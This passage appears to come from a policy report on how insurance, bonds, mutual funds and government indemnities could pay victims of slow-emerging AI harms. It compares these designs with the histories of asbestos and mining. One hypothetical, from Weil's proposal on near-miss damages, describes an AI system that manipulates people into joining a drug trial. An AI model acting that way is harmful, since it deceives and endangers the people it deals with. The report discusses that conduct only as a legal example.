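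How much such a person would get depends on who else has a claim. If Disney's payment is counted as cash, the two sales bring in about $45 million. Suppose secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy take $20 million, leaving $25 million. If ordinary creditors, such as suppliers, and injured users have claims of $50 million each, both groups would receive 25 cents on the dollar. Someone whose injury appears in 2035 would get nothing, because the old company would have distributed the money years before, and an ordinary sale, unlike an asbestos bankruptcy, sets up no trust for later claimants.

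US courts have sometimes let people whose claims emerge after a bankruptcy sale pursue the buyer. Grumman Olson, a maker of truck bodies, sold its business free and clear of claims against it in 2003. Five years later, a driver was hurt in a truck the company had built in 1994. A federal court in New York held in 2012 that the sale order could not block the driver's claim, because people cannot object to a bankruptcy sale before the bankruptcy concerns them. General Motors sold its business in 2009 to a new company, which recalled millions of cars over faulty ignition switches in 2014. A federal appeals court ruled in 2016 that the old company knew or should have known about the defect and should have notified the people affected of the sale, so the sale order did not bar their claims.

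These rulings don't bind a Delaware bankruptcy court, and they remove only the first obstacle. Under most states' law, a company that buys another's assets does not take on its liabilities unless an exception applies, such as when the buyer is a mere continuation of the seller. A former Character.AI user would have to prove both that an exception applies and that they were injured.

The sale may also affect the evidence in future lawsuits. Forty-two state attorneys general objected to the transfer of chats from roughly 21 million US accounts, including more than 2 million belonging to minors. Character.AI responded that no accounts or data of users under 18 would go to Smirks and Pangs. That protects children's privacy, but if the old company deletes those chats when it closes, a person who used the chatbot as a child and sues as an adult may have lost the best record of what it wrote.

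Public accounts of the bankruptcy do not describe Character.AI's liability insurance or explain how the court will treat the remaining injury claims. Bot Mutiny noted in October that the filings it had read did not mention the lawsuits. Users who sue long after the company closes would have to rely on any occurrence policies it held, because claims-made cover would probably have lapsed by then.

### Harm that follows from a design choice

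Occurrence cover is also limited because standard US liability policies define the "occurrence" that causes an injury as an accident. This limit matters for products that companies design to hold people's attention. In a case about Facebook and Instagram, insurers argued that the alleged harm was not accidental.

Meta, which owns both platforms, faces several thousand lawsuits over harm to children, according to Delaware judge Rennie's opinion. Carlton Fields' *No Accident, No Duty to Defend* reports that Rennie ruled Meta's liability insurers had no duty to defend it because none of the allegations described an accidental occurrence. Meta had intended the design choices that maximised engagement, so the court did not consider the resulting harm to children accidental.

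An insurer could make the same argument about a lawsuit over a companion chatbot. To win damages, a family may try to prove that the developer knowingly designed the chatbot to keep a lonely child talking. Stronger evidence of this would also make it easier for the insurer to refuse to pay. A company as rich as Meta can pay the damages itself, but a family that wins its case against a company like Character.AI could collect very little.

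Barnes & Thornburg's *Insurance Coverage for Emerging AI and Social Media Liabilities* disputes the court's reasoning. The law firm sees no clear reason to treat the deliberate design of software differently from that of any other product. A carmaker chooses where to put the fuel tank, but its insurer would normally still treat a fire after a crash as an accident. The firm adds that the ruling dealt only with the duty to defend, not the duty to pay a judgment. That limit helps Meta less than it may seem to, because an insurer must defend a lawsuit if there is any possibility of cover, while its duty to pay is generally narrower. Still, the ruling is one trial court's reading, and suits that allege a malfunction, such as a safety filter that failed, would fit the word "accident" better.

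### What OpenAI and Anthropic have

In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had bought cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks with help from the insurance broker Aon. Another person familiar with the policy said the amount was much lower. A $300 million payout would cover a fifth of the settlement that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had reached a month earlier.

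Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic was using its own funds for part of the payment. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the company's share prospectus later confirmed that insurance had not covered the full cost. A claim for an injury that nobody has yet defined would be harder to insure than this copyright claim, which involved a known number of works and arrived within a few years of the downloads.

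The prospectus, published in October 2026, also warned that losses from a catastrophic AI incident could exceed the capacity of the entire insurance industry. *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its own policies might not provide "sufficient coverage" for harm on that scale. The warning also covers losses beyond insurers' expertise, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

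Investors can sue over risks that a prospectus leaves out, so companies have a legal reason to list every serious danger. Anthropic's warning is therefore not an estimate of how likely such a loss is. Insurers still noticed it, and the head of cyber insurance at Liberty called it "a signal" (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO warning on AI catastrophe risk is “a signal”*). The warning also concerns sudden catastrophes more than slow harm. Insurers fear an event in which one faulty model injures thousands of customers at once, because they could then no longer use premiums from the many customers without claims to pay the few who have them. A slow harm from a widely used model would have the same effect, but the claims would be spread over years.

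Anthropic has also given other companies uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover their losses without limit. For those companies, the indemnities amount to a self-guarantee by Anthropic.

Anthropic can pay a great deal for now. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates from the prospectus that the company had $131 billion on hand, enough for 87 settlements the size of its settlement with authors. It also had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026, so it is in a far stronger position than Character.AI ever was. But it has committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing, about six times its cash. Paying for that computing depends on revenue Anthropic has yet to earn, and the company does not have to keep any of the $131 billion for people who may claim in the 2040s.

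### Silent cover, exclusions and new AI policies

Many liability policies written before 2026 do not mention AI. Insurers call this silent cover. If a company's software injures someone and the policy covers bodily injury without excluding AI, the insurer may have to pay for a risk it never priced.

Something similar happened with cyberattacks. In 2017 malicious software called NotPetya spread around the world and disabled the drug company Merck's computers. Merck claimed about $1.4 billion under property policies that had not been written with such an attack in mind. Its insurers cited an exclusion for acts of war, but a New Jersey appeals court rejected the argument in 2023, and the remaining parties settled. Policyholders benefited from policies that didn't mention cyberattacks only until insurers rewrote them. Lloyd's of London had meanwhile begun to require its insurers to state whether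 each policy covered cyber losses.

US insurers have begun writing exclusions for AI. Verisk, a company that drafts standard policy wording, issued optional generative AI exclusions that insurers could use from January 2026. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (which includes libel) arising from generative AI. A narrower one removes cover only for personal and advertising injury. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an "absolute" exclusion covering any use of AI, for policies that protect directors, professionals and the managers of employee benefit plans. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG and Great American had also asked regulators to approve AI exclusions, although AIG said it had no plans to use them at that time.

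Verisk's wording applies to systems that create content such as text, images or code, which includes companion chatbots and coding assistants. It probably does not apply to a program that only gives patients a risk score, like the biased health algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues examined, so silent cover may last longer for that kind of harm. Berkley's wording would apply to both kinds of system.

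As with asbestos, an exclusion affects only later policies. Suppose a child used a chatbot from 2024 to 2028 and suffered gradual psychological injury, and the developer's insurer added the exclusion in 2026. The 2024 and 2025 policies could still pay if a court accepted that the harm was an accident and a bodily injury, but the policies for 2026 to 2028 would not. Asbestos companies had decades of broad policies, while AI developers have only a few years of policies that don't mention AI, bought when most of them were small.

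Other insurers sell policies written for AI. The German reinsurer Munich Re has offered cover for the performance of AI models since 2018. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian start-up, launched a policy through Lloyd's that can pay for damages and legal costs when an AI tool performs worse than expected. The insurer first tests the model. The policy can then pay if, for example, a chatbot's accuracy falls from 95% to 85% and a customer suffers a loss as a result.

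Such a policy suits a business that fears a sudden drop in quality, but it suits slow harm less well because a model may cause harm while performing exactly as it did in the test. The biased health algorithm, for instance, did what its designers intended, so an insurer that tested only its accuracy would have found no decline and had no reason to pay.

One study mapped the market more widely by coding 55 AI threats against 26 insurance products. That approach can help a company find products that might cover a particular threat. It has limited use for predicting payment, because payment can depend on details such as the meaning of "accident", the amount of cover left that year or, for a harm that surfaces late, the date.

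### Claims that arrive after the policy ends

Cyber insurance and insurance for technology companies' professional mistakes are usually claims-made. Developers often have to buy AI cover through one of these policies or as an addition to one.

Suppose a developer releases a model for screening medical scans in 2026. The developer buys $10 million of claims-made cover every year until it closes at the end of 2030, then pays for a three-year extension. The extension would cover a claim from a patient who finds a missed tumour and sues in 2032, but not from one who sues in 2036, even though the scan took place while the company had cover. At a premium of $300,000 a year, the company would have spent $1.5 million on five policies, none of which could pay the second patient.

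The yearly limit is another problem because all claims in a policy year usually share the same $10 million, and legal costs often count towards it. If 200 patients sue in 2029 and legal costs use up $4 million of the limit, $30,000 is left for each patient.

Claims-made policies have some features that can help late claimants. Many let a company notify its insurer of a problem that may lead to claims, and the insurer then treats later claims from that problem as if they had arrived on the date of the notice. If the developer in the example reported in 2029 that its model was missing a certain type of tumour, its policy might still cover the claim of the patient who sued in 2036. But the company must know about the fault while it is still insured, and describe it in some detail. A general worry that chatbots may affect children's development would not be enough. Policies also often treat related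 claims as a single claim made when the first one arrived. This can extend cover to late victims, but they have to share the earlier policy's limit with the other claimants.

The standard US claims-made form for general liability entitles the buyer to an extension with no end date, for no more than twice the last annual premium, if the buyer asks within 60 days of the policy's end. The developer in the example would pay at most $600,000. The extension would close much of the gap for injuries that had already happened, but insurers do not have to offer AI developers that form, and specialist policies typically limit the extension to a few years. A company running out of money also has little reason to buy coverage for claims made after it has closed.

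The policies that most clearly cover AI now tend to end soonest, while insurers are adding AI exclusions to the older types of policy that could pay claims decades later. The new AI policies may become more generous as insurers gain experience.

### Companies that can pay without insurance

Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta could pay very large awards without insurance. According to their annual reports, Alphabet earned about $100 billion and Meta about $62 billion in 2024, and Microsoft earned about $102 billion in the year to June 2025. A $10 billion judgment would equal about a tenth of a year's profit for Alphabet or Microsoft and a sixth for Meta. No insurer has sold an AI developer a policy close to that size.

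Rich companies have paid for disasters before. BP largely insured itself, and it stayed in business even though the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill had cost it about $65 billion by 2018. Shavell's argument for compulsory insurance is also much weaker for such companies, because a company that can pay for all the harm it causes already has a reason to prevent it. Requiring it to buy a $1 billion policy would add to its costs and do little for anyone injured today.

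The argument is weaker for harm that appears in 20 years. Johns-Manville was a Fortune 500 company when it went bankrupt, and the coal producers that guaranteed their own cleanup had passed a financial test. Technology companies have larger reserves and more varied businesses than either, so the danger is smaller, but nobody can tell from their 2025 accounts what they will own in 2045. A company that can pay also may not do so promptly. Johnson & Johnson could afford its talc claims and still spent more than three years trying to resolve them through subsidiaries in bankruptcy.

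A large company's wealth also helps only the people who can connect their injury to that company. Character.AI's founders came from Google and later returned there, and the families who settled had sued Google as well. Someone harmed by a small developer with no ties to a large company would have only the developer to sue.

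## Proposals to make AI developers insure or set money aside

Nearly all the proposals to make AI developers secure money in advance are designed for a sudden catastrophe. Testing them against slow-emerging harm is therefore a little unfair, and some of them acknowledge this weakness. But these are the designs available to lawmakers, and victims whose harm appears late would fare very differently under each.

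Suppose a developer sells a companion chatbot in 2027 and closes in 2035. In 2042, researchers establish that the chatbot harmed the development of 2,000 children who used it in its first year. Courts value each injury at $100,000, for a total of $200 million. Compensation then depends on who holds money in 2042, how the amount was set, whether the policy or bond has expired, and who pays in the developer's place.

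### The rule for driverless cars

California already requires financial assurance for one kind of AI. Under the state's Vehicle Code, a manufacturer must have $5 million of insurance, a surety bond or proof of self-insurance before it tests driverless cars on public roads.

The rule suits driverless cars because a crash has a date, a place and usually a police report, so a victim rarely needs 15 years to connect an injury to the car. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) doubt that insurers can do much about most AI risks, but make an exception for driverless cars because insurers can collect data on crashes.

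A similar rule would do little for the children in the example. Five million dollars would come to $2,500 a child. If the developer had chosen self-insurance, the children would get nothing, because its promise to pay would have become worthless when it closed.

### Compulsory insurance and damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, has proposed the broadest duty to insure. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil 2026) presents it as an alternative to the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026 that would make the largest developers hire licensed private auditors. Weil objects that an auditor who depends on a developer for repeat business has a reason to be lenient, as credit rating agencies were before the 2008 financial crisis. An insurer, by contrast, loses its own money if it clears a dangerous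 system.

The government would set a minimum amount of cover and check that insurers were solvent, leaving insurers to judge whether a model was safe. Insurers would base premiums on things they could observe before any loss, such as the computing power used in training, safety test results and how widely the developer deploys the model. A system that was hard to evaluate would cost more to insure. Insurers would also have to disclose their risk assessments and would be liable for false ones.

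Each policy would last a year and cover the developer's whole business. A major change, such as a new frontier training run or the release of model weights, would prompt the insurer to reassess the risk.

The Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* says the required amount would rise with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil accepts that regulators would first have to estimate the most harm a system was likely to cause. A regulator making this estimate in 2027 might closely examine whether a chatbot could help with a cyberattack but never consider how it affects a ten-year-old over several years.

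Weil does not specify whether developers should buy occurrence or claims-made policies, and the children's compensation depends on the choice. An occurrence policy from 2027 could still pay in 2042 if no exclusion applied and a court accepted that the injuries began in 2027. Claims-made cover for the chatbot would have ended in 2035 or soon afterwards. Either would satisfy a law that required only "liability insurance".

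Weil's second tool deals with catastrophes too large for any insurer. A court would award punitive damages when an AI system caused a small harm that could easily have been a disaster. In Weil's example, an AI system runs a drug trial and manipulates people into taking part. If some suffered severe side effects and sued, the developer would pay for their injuries and also for the risk that a similar system might deceive its users on a much larger scale.

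The method works only if near misses are much more common than catastrophes. If a court can collect at most M from a developer, and there are n near misses for every catastrophe, the damages can reflect a catastrophe costing up to n × M. If M is $2 billion, that limit is $2 trillion with 1,000 near misses per catastrophe, but only $20 billion with ten. The coronavirus pandemic cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so the damages could fully reflect an AI-enabled disaster of that size only if there were at least 8,000 near misses for each one.

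*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) raises several objections to basing punitive damages on the chance of a disaster that did not happen. Courts have never used punitive damages this way, and doing so may violate the constitutional right to due process. Judges and juries would have to estimate that chance, and their estimates would vary widely. Developers might decide that good lawyers were a safer investment than safety research.

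Slow-emerging harm poses a more basic difficulty because someone must first notice a near miss. If nobody connects the chatbot to any injury before 2042, no court can award punitive damages while the developer still exists. Even an early award might not help later victims. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, discusses sending part of the punitive damages to an AI safety fund to pay for prevention.

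### A mutual insurer for catastrophes

Trout thinks a broad duty to insure would achieve little. If many companies had to buy about $100 million of cover each, insurers would compete on price, exclude catastrophes where they could, and wait for claims data. The largest developers would use captive insurers, which have little reason to challenge their owners.

Trout instead proposes a mandate for only the few frontier developers. Each would need at least $2 billion of cover for specific catastrophic risks, such as the failure of critical infrastructure or an attack with biological weapons, and insurers could not exclude those risks. The mandate would bar captive insurers that serve only their parent company. Insurers would also need a strong financial rating, which makes them more likely to still be in business decades later.

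No insurer sells such a policy. Insurers told Trout that they might offer up to a few hundred million dollars of cover for an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the limit. They would probably refuse to cover much more than $500 million. At the same rates, $2 billion of cover would cost a developer $120 million to $200 million a year.

Trout suggests two ways to find the rest. Developers could form a mutual, an insurance company that its customers own. If they didn't, the government could make existing insurers join a pool and sell the cover together. Trout prefers the mutual because its members would share the savings from preventing accidents and could lend it engineers to assess risk. Nuclear plant owners run a similar company, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited.

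*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, Trout and Kvist, 2026) develops the idea of a mutual that would enforce safety standards, have members review one another's incidents and pool money for safety research. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) places the mutual within a larger structure. Traditional insurers would share their expertise but could not supply most of the money. Catastrophe bonds, shared liability among developers and a government backstop could add to what the mutual could pay.

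Several of these authors have a commercial interest in these proposals. Trout, Kvist and Dattani work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that could gain business from an insurance mandate. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) discloses that Trout finished the underlying research before joining the company and that the company did not fund it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* has many authors, including employees of the insurers QBE and Generali and the broker Aon, people from OpenAI and Anthropic, and Weil, who does not work for an insurer. They do not all endorse every claim in the paper.

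The narrow mandate would probably leave out the children in the example, because gradual psychological injury is not on its list of catastrophes. The broad mandate that Trout rejects would be more likely to include them. Trout acknowledges that regulation through insurance struggles with diffuse harms, risks that take a long time to appear, and injuries with no clear chain of causes.

Even if lawmakers added such injuries to the list, a mutual might not keep the money long enough. Mutuals return surpluses to their members, which is part of their appeal. Suppose this one collects $150 million in premiums for 2027, receives no claims, and returns $100 million as surplus in 2032. At 4% interest, the remaining $50 million would grow to about $74 million by 2042, far less than the $200 million bill. The mutual could ask its current members for the rest, but they would be paying for a former rival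 that closed seven years earlier.

### Charging the rest of the industry

In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) proposes that if a frontier developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all the damage, the other frontier developers would have to cover the rest. Friedman, a law student who was a research fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, took the idea from the state associations that pay policyholders when an insurer fails.

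Each company's share would depend on its risk score, which might combine its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. If a catastrophe cost $10 billion and the responsible developer could pay only $4 billion, three other companies with risk scores of 50, 30 and 20 would cover the remaining $6 billion by paying $3 billion, $1.8 billion and $1.2 billion.

Friedman expects this to make companies watch one another. A developer that might have to pay for a competitor's mistake has a reason to press that competitor for better safeguards or share its own safety tools. However, a company might take more risks if others share the cost. Friedman's main answer is that the others should pay only after the responsible company has run out of money.

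This proposal directly addresses the possibility that the developer will have disappeared. If the law still existed in 2042, whichever companies were then at the frontier would owe the money, so no insurance policy or fund from 2027 would have to last until then.

But no money would be set aside, so payment would depend on those companies' finances in 2042. A company founded in 2038 might owe a large share, although it could not have monitored anyone in 2027. British insurers that pay today's asbestos levy are in much the same position. Friedman has catastrophes in mind, so 2,000 injuries worth $200 million might fall below the threshold. Lawmakers would also need to let victims establish liability when the developer no longer exists.

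### Bonds whose investors get their money back

Investors in catastrophe bonds pay before a disaster, so the money does not have to be collected afterwards. Insurers have used these bonds for hurricanes and earthquakes since the 1990s. Reti and Weil (2026) propose a version for AI in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*.

A developer would set up a separate company to issue the bond. Investors would deposit money with that company, which would hold it in safe assets. The developer would pay the investors a yearly fee, called a coupon. If a defined AI disaster occurred, some or all of the deposit would pay for the damage. Otherwise, the investors would get their money back when the bond ended.

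Reti and Weil assume that investors would expect to lose 2% of their deposit in an average year. Because the risk is so uncertain, investors would want an extra return of four to six times that amount. Developers would therefore pay a coupon of 10% to 14% of the deposit each year. Five developers paying $10 million each per year would support a fund of roughly $350 million to $500 million. An independent index of each developer's safety practices would raise or lower its coupon.

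The bond's terms must define the event that releases the money. A court judgment is accurate but slow. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set level of resources, is quicker to confirm but may not match the harm people suffer. The bond could also pay when total AI losses across the industry passed a set amount, although this would weaken each developer's reason to be careful.

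A related design, the AI risk bond, lets each developer write its own definition. Auditors would rate the developer's risk management, and investors would demand a higher return if the definition was vague or the system poorly understood. Suppose a safe investment pays back r for each dollar, and investors expect to lose everything on the bond with probability p. Investors who care only about the average result need a return R for which (1 − p)R = r. If the safe investment pays 4% (r = 1.04) and p is 2%, they need about 6.1%. Cautious investors would want more, and investors would accept less for a safer system.

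Catastrophe bonds typically last three to five years, so they can end before anyone discovers a slow-emerging injury. In the example, investors deposit $200 million in 2027 for a four-year bond, and the developer pays them coupons of $20 million to $28 million a year. Nobody notices any injury by 2031, so the investors get back the full $200 million, as the contract promised. By then they have also received $80 million to $112 million in coupons. When researchers identify the injury in 2042, the bond has been over for 11 years and none of its money is available to victims.

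Some catastrophe bonds let the issuer keep the deposit for longer while it counts the losses from a disaster. This helps after a hurricane, when everyone knows the disaster has happened, but not in 2031, when nobody knows there are any losses to count.

The developer could issue a new bond every four years. But each bond would have to cover products sold in 2027, and investors who suspected a problem could refuse to buy it. The series would also end when the developer closed in 2035, unless it had paid for later bonds in advance.

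Cost is another obstacle. At 4% interest, the coupons on a 15-year, $200 million bond would have a present value of about $222 million to $311 million. Putting $111 million in a trust in 2027 would produce $200 million by 2042 at the same rate, and any unused money could go back to the developer's owners. The bond does provide the full $200 million from the first day, which is useful for a catastrophe in year two but unnecessary for a harm that takes 15 years to appear.

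The bond's definition of the triggering event may exclude the children anyway. A developer in 2027 cannot write a precise trigger for an injury that nobody will describe until 2042. Using a court judgment as the trigger would avoid this problem, but only if the court ruled before the bond ended. Trout and colleagues add that catastrophe bonds supply only about 0.5% of cover in the cyber insurance market, partly because investors must deposit the whole sum.

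### A government indemnity

Trout's 2024 paper proposes that the government promise to pay for AI disasters that no insurer can cover. Every developer whose training run exceeded a certain amount of computing would have to join the program and pay a fee for each run. The government is more likely than any insurer or developer to still exist in 2042, when a claim might need to be paid.

The fee would depend on risk. If a government agency valued a disaster at $1 trillion and experts thought a training run had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing it, the fee would be $100 million. A yearly survey of experts, including the developers, would supply the probabilities.

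Developers would have a reason to give low estimates, so Trout proposes a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an estimate and predicts how the others will answer. Answers that are more common than the group predicted score higher. If 30% of the experts choose a probability of 1%, but the group expected only 15% to do so, that answer scores well. An expert who believes that most of the others are honest scores best by being honest too. The government could also ignore a developer's own answer when setting that developer's fee.

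Trout would use the revenue for AI programmes in the public interest, including safety research. Developers would choose projects to support, and the government would add more money to those with several backers. Under the usual formula, a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. If four developers gave $1 million each, the project would receive $16 million, including $12 million from the government. If a single developer gave $4 million, the government would add nothing.

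This spending might prevent disasters, but the fees from 2027 would not be available to victims in 2042, so taxpayers would have to pay. The children might not qualify either, because the survey would cover disasters the government had already listed, and $200 million is small enough for private insurers. Trout also recommends an expiry date so that the programme doesn't outlast its usefulness. Unless the law protected claims from earlier training runs, the programme could expire before anyone recognised the injury.

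The table applies the same four questions to each design.

| Design | Who holds money in 2042 | Basis for the amount | Expired by 2042? | Who pays if the developer is gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's driverless car rule | An insurer or surety, or nobody if the company self-insured | Fixed by law at $5 million | Depends on the policy or bond | The insurer or surety, up to the limit |
| Weil's compulsory insurance | The 2027 insurer, if the policy was occurrence cover | Regulator's estimate of likely maximum harm | No for occurrence cover, yes for claims-made | The 2027 insurer, or nobody |
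| Trout's narrow mandate and Dattani's mutual | The mutual, if it kept enough in reserve | At least about $2 billion per developer in Trout's version | Depends on the policy | The mutual, if it covers this kind of harm |
| Friedman's shared liability | Nobody in advance | Damages the developer could not pay | No, if the law remains | Other frontier developers, if the harm counts as a catastrophe |
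| Catastrophe bonds and AI risk bonds | Nobody, because investors have their money back | What developers and investors agree | Yes | Nobody |
| Trout's government indemnity | No dedicated fund | Unpaid losses from listed disasters | Possibly | Taxpayers, if the programme covers the harm |

### Whether insurers would make AI safer

Weil and Trout want insurance to prevent harm as well as pay for it. Schwarcz and Wolff think insurers will mostly fail to prevent harm, because insurers have tried to prevent cyberattacks for more than two decades and achieved little.

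Cyber insurers lacked data from the start. Companies did not have to report most attacks and preferred to keep them quiet. Attackers also changed their methods, so past claims were a poor guide to future losses. In 2019 and 2020, a surge in ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, caught insurers unprepared, and they doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

Insurers also struggled to tell careful customers from careless ones. They relied on long questionnaires that missed important technical details. They based most premiums on a company's revenue and industry, so a company that improved its security saved little. An insurer that insisted on a closer inspection risked losing the customer to a competitor.

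Insurers also didn't know which safeguards worked best. After an attack, the lawyers they supplied sometimes discouraged investigators from recording what had gone wrong, in case opponents used the record in court. Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that cyber insurance helped companies limit their liability but did little to reduce the danger. They expect AI insurance to have the same result for many systems, and would prefer that governments require companies to report risks and incidents.

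Trout concedes that insurers will find it hard to price the risk of an individual AI company, but argues that a government agency would find it just as hard. Even crude premiums can help. If an insurer charges more as a developer deploys its model more widely, the developer has a reason to slow down, even if the insurer can't judge the developer's safety work. Insurers can also refuse to cover companies that lack basic protections, as cyber insurers do with customers who don't use two-factor authentication.

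Trout also answers that cyber insurance is the wrong model. An insurer facing a single $2 billion loss cannot wait for claims the way insurers competing to sell small policies can. The insurer that covers US nuclear plants adjusts premiums based on what its inspectors find. It is the only insurer selling the cover that the law requires, so a plant owner cannot switch to a more lenient one.

Insurers grade how strictly each community enforces its building code and set premiums accordingly, which encourages local governments to adopt codes, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*.

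Trout has the better case for hazards that an engineer can inspect, and the fall in leaks after Michigan's fuel tank owners turned to private insurers supports it. A chatbot's effect on a child over 15 years is closer to the situation Schwarcz and Wolff describe, in which there are no claims data and no agreed safeguards. An insurer that sells claims-made cover in 2027 and stops in 2030 will also never pay for an injury that appears in 2042, so it has no financial reason to prevent one.

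Weil argues that precautions against ordinary losses, such as better security and closer monitoring of AI agents, also reduce the risk of catastrophe. These precautions would not necessarily protect the children. A developer could secure its model against theft and still sell a chatbot that harms people who use it as intended.

Trout's own review of past disasters suggests that insurers handle dangers they have identified reasonably well and those they have not identified badly. The terrorist attacks of September 2001 and the long closures of the coronavirus pandemic both surprised them. Naming a danger can help insurers price it, even when their models are uncertain. The federal government has required insurers for years to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, wants the same requirement for the most severe AI risks. The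 government could also require insurers to price a hypothetical slow-emerging injury.

### Insurance without liability

Liability insurance pays only when the policyholder is legally responsible. Weil and Arnold (2025) argue in their comments on a California policy report, *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, that insurance probably will not work without clear liability, even if a state makes it compulsory. If developers do not expect to pay for a harm, an insurer has no reason to charge for covering it or to demand precautions against it. Friedman makes the same point about shared liability, under which the other developers owe nothing until a court has found one of them responsible.

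US law is unclear on liability for AI harms. Weil argues that under ordinary negligence law, a developer that ran all the standard tests would probably escape liability, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were weak. In the example, a court would judge the developer by what careful developers did in 2027, when nobody was testing for the injury.

Weil would apply strict liability, as courts do when someone uses explosives or keeps a wild animal, but victims would still have to prove that the chatbot caused their injuries. Trout also favours it, because it gives an insurer less to gain from legal manoeuvres. Under negligence law, for example, an insurer that covers the whole industry can reduce claims by keeping the industry's standards low.

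Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, argues that stricter liability could leave the people it protects worse off. They would pay much more to insure against injury, and the improvement in safety might not be worth the extra expense.

The European Parliament passed a resolution in favour of compulsory liability insurance for certain operators of high-risk AI (Faure and Li, 2022). The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains no such requirement.

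Time limits could defeat even a well-insured claim. Some US states bar product liability lawsuits a fixed number of years after the sale, often 10 or 12, even if the victim could not have known about the injury. If such a limit applied to the chatbot, the children's claims would have expired before anyone discovered the harm. The 2027 insurer would then owe them nothing, even if it were still solvent and its occurrence policy still valid.

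## What the cases share and how AI harm differs

Every proposal for AI draws on arrangements tried in other industries. The table compares those arrangements on five points. A backstop is a government or industry fund that pays when the responsible company and its assurance cannot.

| Arrangement | Amount estimated correctly? | Money held outside the company? | Failures came together? | Cover lasted as long as the harm? | Backstop? |
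|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardrock mine bonds | Often far too low for water treatment | Mostly | Yes at Pegasus, which left four mine complexes | No | Taxpayers |
| Coal cleanup self-bonds | Hardly tested | No | Yes | Yes, because the companies survived | Bond pools in some states |
| Black lung self-insurance | No | About 3% of the liability in three bankruptcies | Yes | No | Federal fund, itself in debt |
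| Manville asbestos trust | No, claims reached eight times the highest forecast | Little except insurance before the bankruptcy | Yes, about 100 asbestos companies by 2011 | Yes, but mostly at 4% to 10% of a claim's value | None |
| British employers' insurance | No | Yes | Some insurers failed | Mostly, after long lawsuits | Levies on other insurers |
| Hazardous waste sites | Often too low | Partly, since companies may self-guarantee | Not the main problem | Often not, since care normally ends after 30 years | Superfund and state budgets |
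| Texas oil well bonds | No | Yes | Little tested | Yes, but for a fraction of the cost | State plugging programme |
| Michigan fuel tank insurance | Roughly, from past cleanups | Yes | Little tested | Only for leaks found soon after a policy ended | State fund, closed to new claims |
| Nuclear plants | Revised regularly for dismantling, untested for a severe accident | Yes for dismantling, mostly no for accidents | Possible after an accident | Designed to | Congress may pay |

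Underestimates are the most common failure. They were worst where the harm was still developing when the funding amount was set, as with acid drainage and asbestos disease. Texas differs because officials could have calculated the cost of plugging a well, but the legislature set the bonds at a fraction of that cost.

Holding the money outside the company protected it from other creditors but did not make up for a low cost estimate. The water treatment trust for the Zortman and Landusky mines survived Pegasus's bankruptcy but held less than half of what Montana expected to need.

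The backstop mattered most for people who were already ill. The Manville trust had no backstop. Former coal miners, by contrast, still receive black lung benefits even though their bankrupt employers had posted almost no collateral. British workers exposed to asbestos after 1972 also had a right to full payment, even though the insurer Chester Street could pay only 5% of its debts.

But these backstops did little to prevent harm, because careful and careless companies paid the same rate. The measured falls in pollution came in Texas and Michigan, where companies had to pay a surety or insurer in advance and the price could reflect their record. So the features that prevented harm were mostly different from those that ensured late victims were paid.

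These nine cases are not a random sample. Failures attract auditors and lawsuits, while few people study a mine whose bond paid for everything.

### Small companies and delayed hazards

Assurance rules can also fail if the dangerous work moves to a different company. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) argued in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards* that delayed harm encourages this. Large damages give a company a strong reason to avoid paying, and the long gap between exposure and disease gives it time to stop doing the hazardous work itself and buy from a small supplier with few assets.

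Ringleb and Wiggins tested the idea on US data from 1967 to 1980, because liability rules changed in the early 1970s. They measured how hazardous an industry was by how often its workers encountered proven or suspected carcinogens, and compared this with the rate at which small firms entered. Van ’t Veld, Rausser and Simon (1997) describe the association as strong in *The Judgment Proof Opportunity*. Ringleb and Wiggins concluded that the wish to evade liability had increased the number of small corporations in the US economy by roughly 20%. Brooks (2002) quotes this figure in *Liability and Organizational Choice*.

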